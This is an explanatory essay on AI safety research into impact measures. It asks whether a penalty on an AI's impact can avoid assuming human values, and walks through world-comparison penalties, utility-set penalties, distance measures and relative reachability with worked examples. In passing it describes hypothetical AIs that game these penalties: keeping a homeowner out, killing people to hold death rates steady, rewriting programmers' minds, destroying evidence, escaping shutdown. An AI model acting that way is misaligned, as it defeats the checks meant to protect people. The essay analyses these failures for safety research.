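# Can an AI's impact be measured without assuming anyone's values?

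## The question and the terms it uses

An impact measure is a rule that assigns a number to how much an agent's action changes things. Researchers in AI safety want such rules mainly so that they can penalise an AI for causing large changes, and they have proposed quite a few over the past decade. Many of them hoped for a measure that is value-neutral, meaning that its definition contains no information about what any particular person or group cares about. Researchers disagree about whether a value-neutral measure can exist and still be useful for penalising large changes.

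The physical size of a change can differ greatly from how much it matters to people. When someone knocks a vase off a shelf and it smashes, a kilogram or so of ceramic moves a metre and changes shape. That is a tiny physical event, but the owner may have lost the one thing her grandmother left her. A huge physical change can also matter to no one. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), imagined a jumbling of stars that nobody can ever reach, which would displace more mass than almost any other event.

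The same event can also matter more to some people than to others. Turner (2019) observed in *Deducing Impact* that a traffic jam is a big deal to commuters who are running late and to hardly anyone else. Anyone building an impact measure therefore has to decide what to count. A measure based on displaced matter would rank the stars far above the vase, but the vase's owner would rank the vase higher.

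### Why penalise impact at all

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer and the reward doesn't include the vase. The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such disruption in advance. When a reward covers only one aspect of a room, it gives no weight to the rest, so the robot may damage something for even a tiny gain on the task.

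The same gap gets worse with a more capable AI. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, pointed out that an AI could satisfy the goal "filter spam" by shutting down the entire internet, and "cure this person's cancer" by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. Designers can add safety clauses (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone, don't make people less happy), but the list has to grow as the AI becomes more powerful. They proposed instead to leave the goal crude and give the AI a reason to have little impact on the world. Such an AI would filter a few more messages and change little else.

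*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, distinguishes work on "value specification", which tries to get the AI's goal right, from work on "error tolerance", which tries to keep the AI from doing great damage when the goal is somewhat wrong. It places impact measures in the second group.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets, for a total of 2,211 runs. In 15.2% of the runs, the model did something the user had not authorised, such as contacting the wrong person. The figure was 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal and 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for the same pattern in coding agents, which may finish a harmless job but delete unrelated files along the way. The first benchmark needs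 a separate check for each task of which actions the user had authorised. This is feasible for 201 tasks written by people who knew what the user wanted, but a general impact measure would have to work in situations where nobody has written such a check.

### Why researchers hoped to leave values out

Turner's essay series *Reframing Impact* describes the aim as a safeguard that might stop a powerful agent with an imperfect goal from ruining things, "without assuming anything about the objective". Here "the objective" means the AI's own goal. Being neutral about human values is an additional requirement, because a penalty could work with any AI goal and still depend on a long account of what people care about.

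The main reason to want a measure that assumes no one's values is that values are hard to specify, and impact measures were an attempt to avoid that task. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that research on side effects pursues a "minimalistic value alignment". She uses "side effect" to mean an impact that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's goal. A general heuristic such as low impact may be easier to specify than everything humans want, and an AI that follows it might disappoint its users without causing a catastrophe.

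*Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, states the hope more precisely. It treats the world as a vast set of variables. Which ones an AI must not disturb depends in complicated ways on what people value, and a designer who tries to list them will miss some. But "have fewer side effects" might have a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training.

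Neutrality would also keep one mistake about human values from spoiling both the AI's goal and its impact penalty. The penalty is most useful when the goal is wrong, but if both draw on the same learned picture of human values, the penalty may be wrong too. And if a penalty could reliably tell good changes from bad ones, the designers could have the AI optimise for good changes instead, and would need little of the rest of the design.

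A comment on LessWrong's copy of *Low impact* calls the hand-written list a straw man. A more realistic alternative to neutrality is an agent that predicts whether a person would call a given change problematic, and leaves the variable alone if so. People would then supply information for the predictions without having to spell out injunctions. An agent that predicts badly would be unsure about many variables, and could respond by being careful with all of them. This weakens the case for neutrality but does not remove it, because the agent's safety depends on how well it has learned what people mind, or at least on how well it can identify what it has failed to learn.

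Arbital's own example shows how easily a measure of impact can come to depend on values again. In it, an AI is told to paint all cars pink. People will notice that their cars are pink, which is an acceptable effect. But if the paint consists of self-replicating nanomachines, they may also eat bystanders. Both effects follow from the completed task. A designer who separates them by calling one okay and the other bad has given up the simplicity that made low impact attractive. Taylor and colleagues describe a less obvious version of the problem, in which an AI builds a house and then lowers its impact score by keeping the owner from moving in.

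Values also enter through the argument for penalizing side effects. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average because they disturb a status quo that may already reflect human preferences, which is a claim about what people want. The formula for the penalty can still be neutral when the reason for using it depends on values.

### States, policies and optimal value

Most proposals take their terms from reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A utility function describes a goal by giving each outcome a score, such as 10 for a day that ends with a clean office and 0 for any other day. A reward function scores single states or steps, for example by giving one point each time a robot drops a piece of litter in the bin. Taylor and colleagues instead use "utility" when the goal concerns the world as the AI models it,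 and "reward" when the AI receives the score as one of its basic inputs.

A Markov decision process models an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. For a robot in a room with a vase, a state might be the robot's position and whether the vase is broken. The actions might be standing still or stepping in one of four directions, and stepping onto the vase's square might break the vase nine times in ten. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, such as "head for the door and go around anything fragile".

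Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, include two further ingredients in the model: a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With these one can define the optimal value of a state, which is the most discounted reward an agent can expect from there if it follows the best available policy:

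V(s) = max over policies of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E stands for the expected, or average, result, and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot earns a single point when it reaches the door. Three steps from the door, the optimal value is 0.9³, or about 0.73. Five steps away it is about 0.59, and if a wall blocks every route it is 0. "Value" in this formula is a technical term for how well an agent can do by a given goal, which can be one that no human has ever had.

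### Goal minus penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein wrote the general form of the proposal as

U = u − μR

The AI maximises U = u − μR. The function u describes its active goal, such as curing cancer, R is the penalty for impact, and the number μ sets how heavily the penalty weighs. u is meant to have an upper limit that the AI can easily come close to, while R is meant to have none. This prevents the AI from accepting an enormous impact in exchange for an enormous gain in u.

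In a Markov decision process, Krakovna and colleagues subtract a scaled deviation from the reward at every step. The deviation measures how far the resulting state is from a baseline state. The baseline is the course of events used to judge the action's impact, for instance the room as it would look if the robot had stood still. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) accordingly splits the design of a penalty into the choice of a baseline, a deviation measure and a scale.

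Each of these matters. Amodei and colleagues warn that if the baseline is the room's initial state, the robot will resist every change, including those caused by nature and other people. Lindner and colleagues note that if the baseline is inaction, the actions of an AI driving a car on a highway are compared with a likely crash.

Two examples from Krakovna and colleagues show the effect of the scale μ. In one, a vase stands on a robot's shortest path across a room. In the other, a robot has to break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going round the vase loses 1 point, making the omelette gains 50, and either breakage has R = 5. With μ = 1, the penalty for a breakage is 5, which is more than 1 but less than 50, so the first robot goes round the vase and the second breaks the eggs. With μ = 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.5 and the first robot breaks the vase. With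 μ = 20, it rises to 100 and the second robot doesn't make the omelette. In practice, designers often start with a high μ and lower it until the AI behaves as they wish. Lindner and colleagues caution that a single reduction may turn an AI that does nothing into one that is unsafe.

R is the same for the vase and the eggs in this example. The designer encoded the fact that eggs are for breaking in u, by giving the omelette a high reward. The choice of μ is also a judgement, partly about how far the designer trusts u. A neutral impact measure therefore doesn't require the rest of the AI to be free of human wishes. The dispute is about R, which is defined by the baseline and the deviation measure.

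The question is also about whether R is useful, because neutrality alone is easy to achieve. If R counted everything that an action affects to any degree, every action would get the same, maximal score, because, as Arbital points out, the twitch of a thumb exerts some infinitesimal force on atoms at the other side of the galaxy. Subtracting the same amount from every option leaves them in the order that u gave them, so the AI would act as if it had no penalty.

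### Two senses of "objective"

Those who hope for neutrality often say that they want impact to be objective, and the word has two senses here.

In the physical sense, an impact is objective if it is a fact about the state of the world, such as how many tonnes moved and how far. Observers with different wishes could agree on the figure, but they would first have to agree on how to describe the world. Amodei and colleagues mention a spinning fan, which is either constant or constantly changing depending on how the designer represents states. Physical size can also mislead badly. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, relay the case of an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, so that the orbits of the planets shift within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing all humans would be trivial in comparison.

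In the other sense, an impact is objective if it matters to agents in a given position whatever their goals. Turner uses "objective impact" in this sense and contrasts it with value impact, which matters only to agents with goals like one's own. Turner lists being locked in a room among events that feel important even though no object has turned into anything else. Hardly any matter moves when the key turns, but the person inside loses out whether she wanted to go to work, visit a friend or rob a bank. The jumbled stars have no impact in Turner's sense, even though they are a huge change in the physical sense.

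A measure of physical change looks easier to compute than a measure of impact on people's goals. As a reader called riceissa commented on TurnTrout's essay, an AI using the second measure apparently needs a detailed understanding of human values before it can tell which of its actions are high-impact. One way to avoid this requirement would be to consider a great many goals at once, without identifying which are human.

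### Three possible answers

One possible answer is that a neutral measure over world states exists, and researchers need only find the right way to compare the world after an AI's action with the world that would have existed otherwise. A second is that a neutral measure exists but concerns agents' power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) continue in this direction, but go further than penalising an AI's impact by proposing that it promote human power directly. The third is that no useful measure is neutral. Krakovna leans this way; she told AXRP that a measure both value-agnostic and useful is probably impossible, and that neutrality may not be so important anyway.

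Lindner and colleagues support the sceptical answer with the example of a chemical plant run by an AI. The AI is rewarded for output and penalised for the mass of waste it produces. Some of the possible reactions give off harmless oxygen and others give off poison. The AI will seek high output with little waste by weight, and the reaction it chooses may be a poisonous one. Changing μ does not help, since a high value shuts the plant down and a low one leaves the risk of poison unchanged. A defender of neutrality can reply that mass was a poor choice of R. Poison kills people, which leaves them unable to pursue any goal, so a measure of power might distinguish the two gases without information about what those people's goals were.

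## Comparing the world with and without the AI

One way to measure an AI's impact is to compare the world where it runs with the world where it never starts. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sketched several versions of this comparison in the forum post *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) and asked readers to help make them rigorous. Armstrong and Levinstein developed them in the paper that contains the formula U = u − μR. The paper is dated 2015, and Armstrong announced it in *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017) as a write-up of the earlier material.

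Armstrong began by observing that knowing a very capable AI's goal helps us predict the future. Someone who plays chess against the computer Deep Blue can't predict its moves, but she can predict that she will lose, because she knows its goal is to win. Similarly, if a superintelligent AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips, that goal is the most important fact anyone could know about the future, and who becomes the next US president hardly matters. Conversely, Armstrong reasoned, if an AI has little impact, its goal should be fairly unimportant information, and a world without the AI should look much like the world with it.

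### The event X

The comparison requires a definition of "the world without the AI". Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that starts only when a signal reaches it through a wire, part of which runs through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking the signal. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that the gas blocks it and the AI stays off. The AI can then estimate the probability of each possible future given X and given ¬X. These conditional probabilities don't depend on how probable X is, so the designers can make X almost certain and still compare the two cases.

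The baseline is a world in which the AI never ran, and choosing it requires no information about human values. But people who found that the AI had failed to start would probably just try again. "Without the AI" might then mean "with the same AI, a day later", and the AI's measured impact would be close to zero. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this problem in a footnote and point to possible patches. Arbital describes a related problem, which it credits to Armstrong, in which two AIs each stand ready to take over the other's task. Each calculates that its own inaction would change little, since the other would do the work, so each assigns itself a low impact however much the two do together.

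Comparing worlds is also difficult because every world in which the AI runs differs physically from every world in which it doesn't, and the difference spreads over time. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore say they want the AI to have no *important* impact. Nobody minds if the atoms that make up the US president end up slightly to the left of where they would have been, but it matters a great deal if the AI escapes, eliminates all humans and rearranges the universe. The distinction depends on what people care about, and Armstrong and Levinstein try four penalties that might capture it without specifying what those things are.

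### Billions of variables

The simplest penalty ignores most physical detail and compares worlds on a long list of variables. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, along with millions or billions of others. Armstrong's post had added ticket prices for travelling circuses and the quantity of pesticide used on strawberries. For any world w, V_w stands for the list of values that the variables take in it. Worlds with the same list belong to the same cell and count as equivalent. The penalty is the largest change that the AI makes to the probability of any cell:

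R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Suppose the list contains only a stock exchange, which ends the day up or down, and a vase, which ends it intact or broken. The possible combinations of these outcomes make four cells.

| Cell | Without the AI | With the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, intact | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| down, intact | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| up, broken | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
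| down, broken | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

R is 0.40 when the designer's list includes the vase. If the designer leaves the vase off, only two cells remain, "up" and "down". Each has a probability of 0.50 both without the AI (0.45 + 0.05) and with it (0.05 + 0.45), so R falls to 0, although the AI has raised the chance of a broken vase from 10% to 90%.

Armstrong and Levinstein would reply that the list should be so long and varied that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing something on it. The list isn't meant to protect vases, and the designers don't have to foresee which variables the AI would disturb. Each added variable multiplies the number of cells, so three hundred variables with two values each give about 10⁹⁰ cells, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The variables don't need careful definitions. The designers could define the Shanghai figures as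 whatever comes out along a certain wire, even in worlds where the exchange has closed. Naiff and Goel add that an AI gains nothing by building a second AI to do the disruptive work, because the variables describe the world and not the first AI's abilities.

R also shrinks as the designer lists more variables, even ones the AI cannot influence. Adding a fair coin to the example splits every cell into two equal halves, so R drops from 0.40 to 0.20. Ten such coins bring it below 0.0004, and the scale μ would have to be far larger to compensate. Adding up the differences over all the cells, as Armstrong's post suggested, avoids this problem. The total in the example stays at 1.6 however many coins the designer adds. But it still falls to 0 when she omits the vase, so the measure still depends on which variables she chooses.

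Armstrong and Levinstein say that the variables must be "well-chosen". Part of choosing them well is technical. The AI's own electricity consumption can't be one of them, because it depends directly on whether the AI runs, but a whole region's consumption can be, if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. The 2012 post also describes the risk that the variables might group together worlds that "we would find very different", or separate worlds that people would regard as practically the same. No technical test can detect those mistakes, because they are mistakes only by the standards of the people who would live in those worlds.

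How much this matters depends on what the list is for. A designer could pick variables for their variety without consulting anyone's wishes, and few people have strong feelings about variables like the rotation of Io. Many different lists might work equally well for stopping an AI that would rebuild the planet, but two lists of a billion variables can lead to opposite decisions about whether an AI may break a vase or close a hospital. According to the 2012 post, even a catastrophe might get past the list, since an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while keeping GDP and the number of cat pictures viewed per minute unchanged.

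### How much anyone would care that the AI ran

A different penalty replaces the list of variables with a large set of utility functions. If the AI has little impact, then learning that it ran should make little difference to how well things are likely to go by any of them. Armstrong and Levinstein write this as

R = max over u′ in 𝒰 and S ⊂ ℱ of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

𝒰 is the set of utility functions, u′ is any one of them, and E is its expected score. ℱ is a large set of facts that could hold whether or not the AI ran, and S is any selection from those facts.

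The vase's owner might give a score of 1 to an intact vase and 0 to a broken one. Her expected score is 0.9 without the AI and 0.1 with it, a difference of 0.8. An investor who cares only about the stock exchange expects a score of 0.5 with or without the AI. R is 0.8 if 𝒰 contains the owner's function and 0 if it contains only the investor's.

Conditioning on the facts in S reveals effects that cancel out on average. Suppose that without the AI the vase always has an even chance of surviving, and that the AI breaks it when the exchange is up and protects it when the exchange is down. The exchange rises on half of all days, so the owner expects 0.5 with or without the AI. But given that the exchange is up today, she expects 0 with the AI and 0.5 without it, and the maximum includes that difference.

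In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest building 𝒰 by having the AI, or some other superintelligence, choose a class of utility functions that probably contains those of actual or potential humans. They want 𝒰 to represent more or less "everything humans may really care about". They would then add a variety of other functions to guard against weaknesses nobody has thought of, and remove any that depend directly on whether the AI ran.

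The penalty stops working if the set includes every possible utility function. One function gives 1 to every world in which the AI ran and 0 to every other world, so its expected score always differs by 1 with and without the AI. Removing that function isn't enough, because others score the temperature of the AI's processor or the position of a nearby speck of dust. With all of them in the set, every action gets the same, highest possible penalty. Someone has to choose which functions to include, and the choice in the footnote is based on human values. Averaging over the functions instead of taking the maximum would give the odd ones less influence, but someone would still have to decide how much weight each function gets.

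The scale of each function matters too. A function that gives an intact vase 10 points describes the same wishes as one that gives it 1 point, but it makes the difference ten times as large. The formula doesn't specify which scale to use, and a designer who chooses one is deciding how much the owner's loss counts relative to the investor's.

### Traces and shapes

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider measuring impact by how hard it is to detect. They imagine someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no record. If people today cannot tell whether he existed, even with all the surviving evidence and a partial description of him, he very probably had little impact.

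One way to turn this comparison into a number is to take all the data in a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years after the AI starts. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power receives a random sample of the data and works out how probable that sample would be if the AI had run and if it had not. R is defined as ρ, the smallest proportion of the data at which one of these probabilities is expected to be more than ten times the other. The factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. The AI is not an ideal reasoner, so it has to estimate what one would conclude. A large ρ means a small impact, so the AI should subtract something like 1 − ρ rather than ρ.

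Suppose the slice contains a million records. If an AI altered ten thousand of them, a sample of a few hundred would probably include at least one altered record. If it altered only one, the sample would have to cover more than half of the records to have a better than even chance of including it.

This approach comes closer to neutrality than a list of variables or a set of utility functions, since nobody has to say which records matter. For the same reason, it can rank a trivial change above a serious one. A harmless dye that tinted every ocean would show up in a tiny sample, but finding evidence of one murder could take far more data. The penalty also gives the AI a reason to destroy evidence. Even the London example depends on how things are described, as Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote. Nobody can tell today whether there was a serial killer called Jack the Ripper with exactly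 100,000 hairs on his head at midnight on 1 January 1888, but that doesn't make him unimportant. They expect the formal version to avoid this difficulty.

The most abstract of their proposals compares only the general shape of the two probability distributions, such as their variance or number of peaks, without matching up individual worlds. Without a powerful AI, probability is spread over many possible futures. With an unconstrained AI, it is likely to be concentrated around the AI's goals. A large difference in shape would therefore be a warning sign.

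The vase example shows how much a comparison of the distributions' shapes can miss. The four cells have the same set of probabilities with and without the AI, two of 0.45 and two of 0.05. The entropy, a standard measure of how uncertain a distribution is, is about 1.47 bits in both cases. The difference in shape is therefore zero, even though the vase has gone from probably safe to probably broken. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that an AI might remake the world to suit its goal while keeping the distribution formally similar to the original. They add that variances and similar quantities depend on how one measures the distance between worlds, and they hope the results will agree across many natural distance measures.

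The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard tool from information theory for comparing distributions, fails here because it is infinite whenever the first distribution gives some probability to an event that the second rules out. Every world without the AI contains ¬X, which has probability 0 once X has happened, so the divergence between the two distributions is infinite whatever the AI does. Over the four cells of the vase example, which leave X out, the divergence is finite, at 2.54 bits. Coarse cells thus make the divergence finite, but the choice of cells is again a problem. Armstrong and Levinstein mention some bounded alternatives but leave open whether any would work.

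Armstrong's post contains another informational idea, which the later paper dropped. It asks whether the AI changes the relative importance of other facts. In an ordinary year, the name of the next US president is more important for predicting the future than whether some very complicated combination of lights and sounds can hack a human mind. If a superintelligent AI tries to seize power that year, the order is probably reversed. An AI that had to leave the whole order intact would find it very hard to take over unnoticed. But Armstrong had no clear way to measure importance. If one keeps track of every particle, a plant in a back garden is as important as a president, because its influence reaches the atoms of the sun within eight minutes. The president is more important only after someone discards most of the physical detail.

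### Permission for wanted effects

A penalty on all large effects also penalizes good ones. Armstrong and Levinstein say they want low *negative* impact, but cannot define in advance which impacts are negative. They are more confident about describing the particular benefit they want from an AI, so they suggest exempting it from the penalty.

One example concerns stock-market advice. The AI recommends one of a thousand stocks. If the AI is off, a random device picks the stock instead. The owners promise to make an announcement, A, if the recommended stock does better than all the others. Without the AI, A has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The AI has to keep its impact low *given A*, so the world in which it gives good advice must resemble the world in which the random device happened to pick the best stock. The AI is allowed to make its owners rich, since a lucky random pick would have done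 the same, but it is not allowed to do much else.

A more elaborate arrangement would let low-impact AIs deflect an asteroid. One AI, Alice, calculates the x-coordinate for aiming a laser, and another, Bob, calculates the y-coordinate. Alice evaluates her actions only by their effects in worlds where Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses without a y-coordinate, so a correct x-coordinate has almost no effect and she can supply it. Bob does the same for worlds where Alice is off. Both are in fact on, so the laser hits the asteroid. In a comment on Armstrong's notice, Vanessa Kosoy objected that people who already have a formal model of the laser and the asteroid could use a safe AI that only does mathematics. If they leave the AI to work out the physics, the "correct" coordinate might achieve its result in a way nobody intended.

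These exemptions deliberately put information about human wishes into R. They add only a little, perhaps a single announcement, which is far less than a theory of what people value. The amount would grow quickly for an AI with many different jobs.

### The chaos problem

Weather is chaotic, so tiny differences grow into large ones. Just by running its processor, an AI may cause one hurricane next year and prevent another. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a very close election. An AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, which leads the voter to choose Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They don't want to call this a high impact, because many minor things could have swung such an election. They therefore count only what the AI can predict beforehand. If it gives Alice the same chance of winning whichever breakfast it serves, the measured impact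 is zero.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who wrote Arbital's article on low impact, predicted in the comments on Armstrong's post that an AI with such a penalty would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale. It would do so to cancel its own butterfly effects and push the world back towards the path it would otherwise have taken. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied that an AI which can always do nothing has no reason to do this. If u lies between 0 and 1, any plan with a penalty above 1 scores worse than doing nothing, which has no penalty. The designers only need to make sure that using nanotechnology on a massive scale reliably gets a penalty above 1.

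Yudkowsky answered that even doing nothing would be penalized, because a differently timed transistor has effects that spread without limit. Christiano replied that the penalty concerns the AI's beliefs. If a hurricane occurs exactly when an odd number out of a million small events take place, and one of them is a coin toss that the AI can't predict, then the chance of a hurricane is 50% whatever the AI does about the others. Even if the AI can predict each event with 99% confidence, switching one of a thousand independent events changes the chance of a hurricane by only about two in a billion. A commenter called wedrifid observed correctly that the influence never quite reaches zero as long as the AI knows something about every event, but an influence this small hardly matters to a penalty.

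Christiano seems to be right about purely chaotic effects. But wedrifid's second example doesn't depend on chaos. Someone asks an AI in a sealed box whether a certain computer program ever halts. The answer "yes" would complete a proof, which would lead to new physics and then to a new source of energy. The AI can foresee all this, and it can also foresee that refusing to answer would reveal how much the answer matters. Whatever it does has a large, predictable effect, which it might go to great lengths to undo. Yudkowsky had a more everyday version in mind, in which the answer causes a researcher to break up with a partner and the AI does everything it can to reunite them.

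Christiano's own design was much narrower, penalising only effects outside the box during the next hour. The operators would destroy the box's contents after thirty minutes, except for a register holding the answer, and read the register once the hour was over. Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure made this arrangement any safer. Christiano described the measure as just a way of formalising "stay in the box", and doubted that anyone could find a broader notion of low impact that still let an AI perform useful tasks.

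Counting only predictable effects also raises a moral question. Yudkowsky asks whether an AI could release poison into the environment as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. A list of variables can deal with this case, because the AI may be able to predict the number of victims without knowing who they are. But that number has to be on the list, and somebody would put it there because they thought deaths were worth counting.

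### A distance between outcomes

Yudkowsky's article on Arbital also considers a more general measure, which would spare designers the work of drawing up a list. Suppose that the AI describes possible worlds in a language that supplies a distance between any two outcomes. The distance should make sense whether the AI thinks in terms of atoms, quarks or moves on a chessboard. The designers pick one policy that counts as doing nothing, and the impact of any other policy π is how far its outcome is expected to lie from the outcome of doing nothing:

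R(π) = E[d(outcome of π, outcome of doing nothing)]

Yudkowsky notes that such a language would be hard to find, but the measure has a problem even if one exists. Measuring distance improves on counting affected particles, which gives every act the same score. However, chaos can still give very different acts similar scores. Suppose the AI switches on a fan, and a year later the molecules of the atmosphere are an average of 1,000 kilometres from where they would have been. If the AI deliberately creates a hurricane, they also end up about 1,000 kilometres away, so an AI that has already switched on the fan incurs almost no extra penalty for the hurricane. Christiano's answer about beliefs would help only if the distance compared what the AI expects, not where each molecule ends up.

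The failure might also come late. During training, an AI with a crude model of the world would conclude that most of its actions leave most things unchanged, and it would seem careful. Once it had learnt enough physics to realise that everything affects everything, all its options would incur roughly the same penalty. By then it might be too clever for anyone to shut down.

Where the distance between the two worlds still works as a measure of impact, an AI can reduce it in ways that nobody wants. After curing cancer, it might kill enough people to keep the annual number of deaths unchanged. It might alter its programmers' minds so that they do what they would have done without it. It might even spread across other galaxies to keep everything there as close as possible to how it would have been if the AI had done nothing.

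Exempting every consequence of completing the task would fix this problem, but it would also exempt the self-replicating pink paint. Yudkowsky lists some cases that a general measure should get right. It should assign a low unwanted impact to a cancer cure that reduces hospitals' incomes and increases the population, but a high one to a nuclear power plant shutdown that releases radioactivity. The larger world population may well be a bigger physical change than the released radioactivity.

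Perhaps one could separate the cases by how typical they are, without mentioning good or bad. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice that it is pink, and very few lead to paint that eats bystanders. But this criterion needs a definition of "most" among all possible ways of painting a car. The nuclear plant is also a problem for it, because people who ask an AI to shut down a reactor want it to take more care than usual about radioactivity, and would not be satisfied with a typical release.

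Turner drew a broader conclusion from failures like these. An event can't matter unless it changes something physical, but many physical changes don't matter. He argued that researchers who ask how different two states of the world are have replaced the question of why some events feel like a big deal with an easier one. He had once made the same mistake by supposing that impact was closely tied to changes in the identities of objects, which leaves out failing a crucial exam or having one's heart broken. Daniel Filan objected in a comment that a safety measure should start from the situations in which an AI might do damage, not from an analysis of the English word "impact". This leaves some room for measures of physical change, since a rule could stop an AI from taking over the planet even if it poorly explained why events matter to people.

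### The hope for a simple core

These failures don't prove that a better definition is impossible. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, still hoped that "big impact" would turn out to be a simpler idea than "bad impact". An AI that avoided every big impact, or checked each one with its users first, would avoid the big bad ones. Similarly, a bank that phones customers about every transfer above £10,000 doesn't have to know which transfers are fraudulent. But the bank's rule is useful because it measures transfers in money, which is what customers are afraid of losing. A rule that flagged the transfers with the longest reference numbers would be just as simple, but it wouldn't protect customers.

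Yudkowsky accepts that separating good consequences from bad ones may require values, but suggests that an impact measure could still be useful. People could approve the few side effects they want, such as more people being alive after a cure for cancer, and the AI would minimise the rest. Or the measure could sort a plan's effects by size, so that the operators hear about the largest first. In both cases people make the value judgements, and only the measurement of size has to be value-neutral.

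In the discussion on Arbital, Christiano suggested the alternative of an AI that predicts which changes people would call problematic. He argued that this could do everything an explicit impact measure does. Suppose an AI can't learn the complicated idea of an important change, but can learn the simpler idea of a big one. If 1% of big changes are important, a reasonable learner will do at least as well as one that gives each big change a 1% chance of being important. It will therefore use size as a clue without being told to. Christiano also thought that machine learning had a better record than hand-written definitions, and that low impact seemed unlikely to have a clean theoretical specification.

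Yudkowsky gave two reasons for still wanting an explicit measure. The first AIs to need one might not be intelligent enough for their designers to rely on all of this learning. And an AI trained on examples might learn a peculiar version of low impact that works only until its options expand, much as an image classifier works until it meets a strange pattern of static. Understanding the core of the idea would give people less reason to worry about that. Human checking would not make up for a bad predictor. Ten checkers who each do 4 detailed and 40 quick checks a day can check 440 items, so they would miss a catastrophe that the AI ranks as the 1,000th most worrying item.

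Christiano's argument shows that a good learner would do just as well without an explicit measure. It doesn't cover the learners Yudkowsky worries about, which aren't good enough or fail in unfamiliar situations. Neither of them offers a neutral measure that works. Christiano's alternative openly relies on human judgements. Krakovna recalled on AXRP that Armstrong also came to think an AI needs to know something about human preferences.

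Naiff and Goel take a position between these two. They hold that what counts as impact depends on what people care about, but that an AI could learn it more easily than it could learn human values as a whole. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful, though not that it was good. Overestimating impact is also safer than underestimating it, because an AI that overestimates its impact merely gets less done. Rough proxies may be enough, too. People who cared nothing for the moon itself would still rightly treat its disappearance as a huge impact, because it would change so much that they do care about. Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate classifier on people's ratings of how impactful an AI's actions are.

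Where people's ratings differ, one cautious proposal is to count an action as impactful if it is impactful to anyone. For two people with impact functions d_A and d_B, the AI would use the higher score. This works well for two people who mostly agree. But if the rule covered everyone alive, one person who objects to every change would give every action a high score, which is the same problem that arises with the set of all utility functions. To avoid it, somebody would have to decide whose objections to leave out.

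## A vase, a painted wall and distant stars: which states stay within reach

An impact measure can also compare what an agent could still do in two worlds, rather than the worlds themselves. Krakovna and colleagues introduced such a measure, relative reachability, in 2018. An agent that smashes a vase can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole, while an agent that walks round it still can. Relative reachability averages such losses over every state of the environment. The measure looks neutral because nobody has to label any state good or bad.

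### Counting lost states

The reachability of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is the discount factor. R is the optimal value of x for an agent that gets a single point for reaching y. Here γ may also equal 1, in which case delay does not reduce R, and R is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

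A simple penalty would be 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the state after the agent's action and s′ is the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues call this unreachability. It takes its highest value, 1, whenever the agent has no way back to the baseline, so an action that breaks a hundred vases scores the same as one that breaks a single vase. Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state z:

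d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × sum over all z of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

|S| is the number of states. For each z, the formula takes the reachability from the baseline and subtracts the reachability from where the agent is now. Negative results count as 0, so gaining access to one state never makes up for losing access to another. A rule that only compared the total amount of choice would let an agent destroy a vase and put something equally versatile in its place.

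Krakovna and colleagues consider a room with two vases, in which the agent's task is to do nothing. The room has four possible states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Suppose γ is 1 and broken vases can't be mended. With both vases whole, the agent can reach all four states. If it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach two of them, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. If the second vase would have broken anyway, only two states are reachable from the baseline. If the agent breaks the first vase instead, it can no longer reach one of those two, so the score is 1/4, or 0.25.

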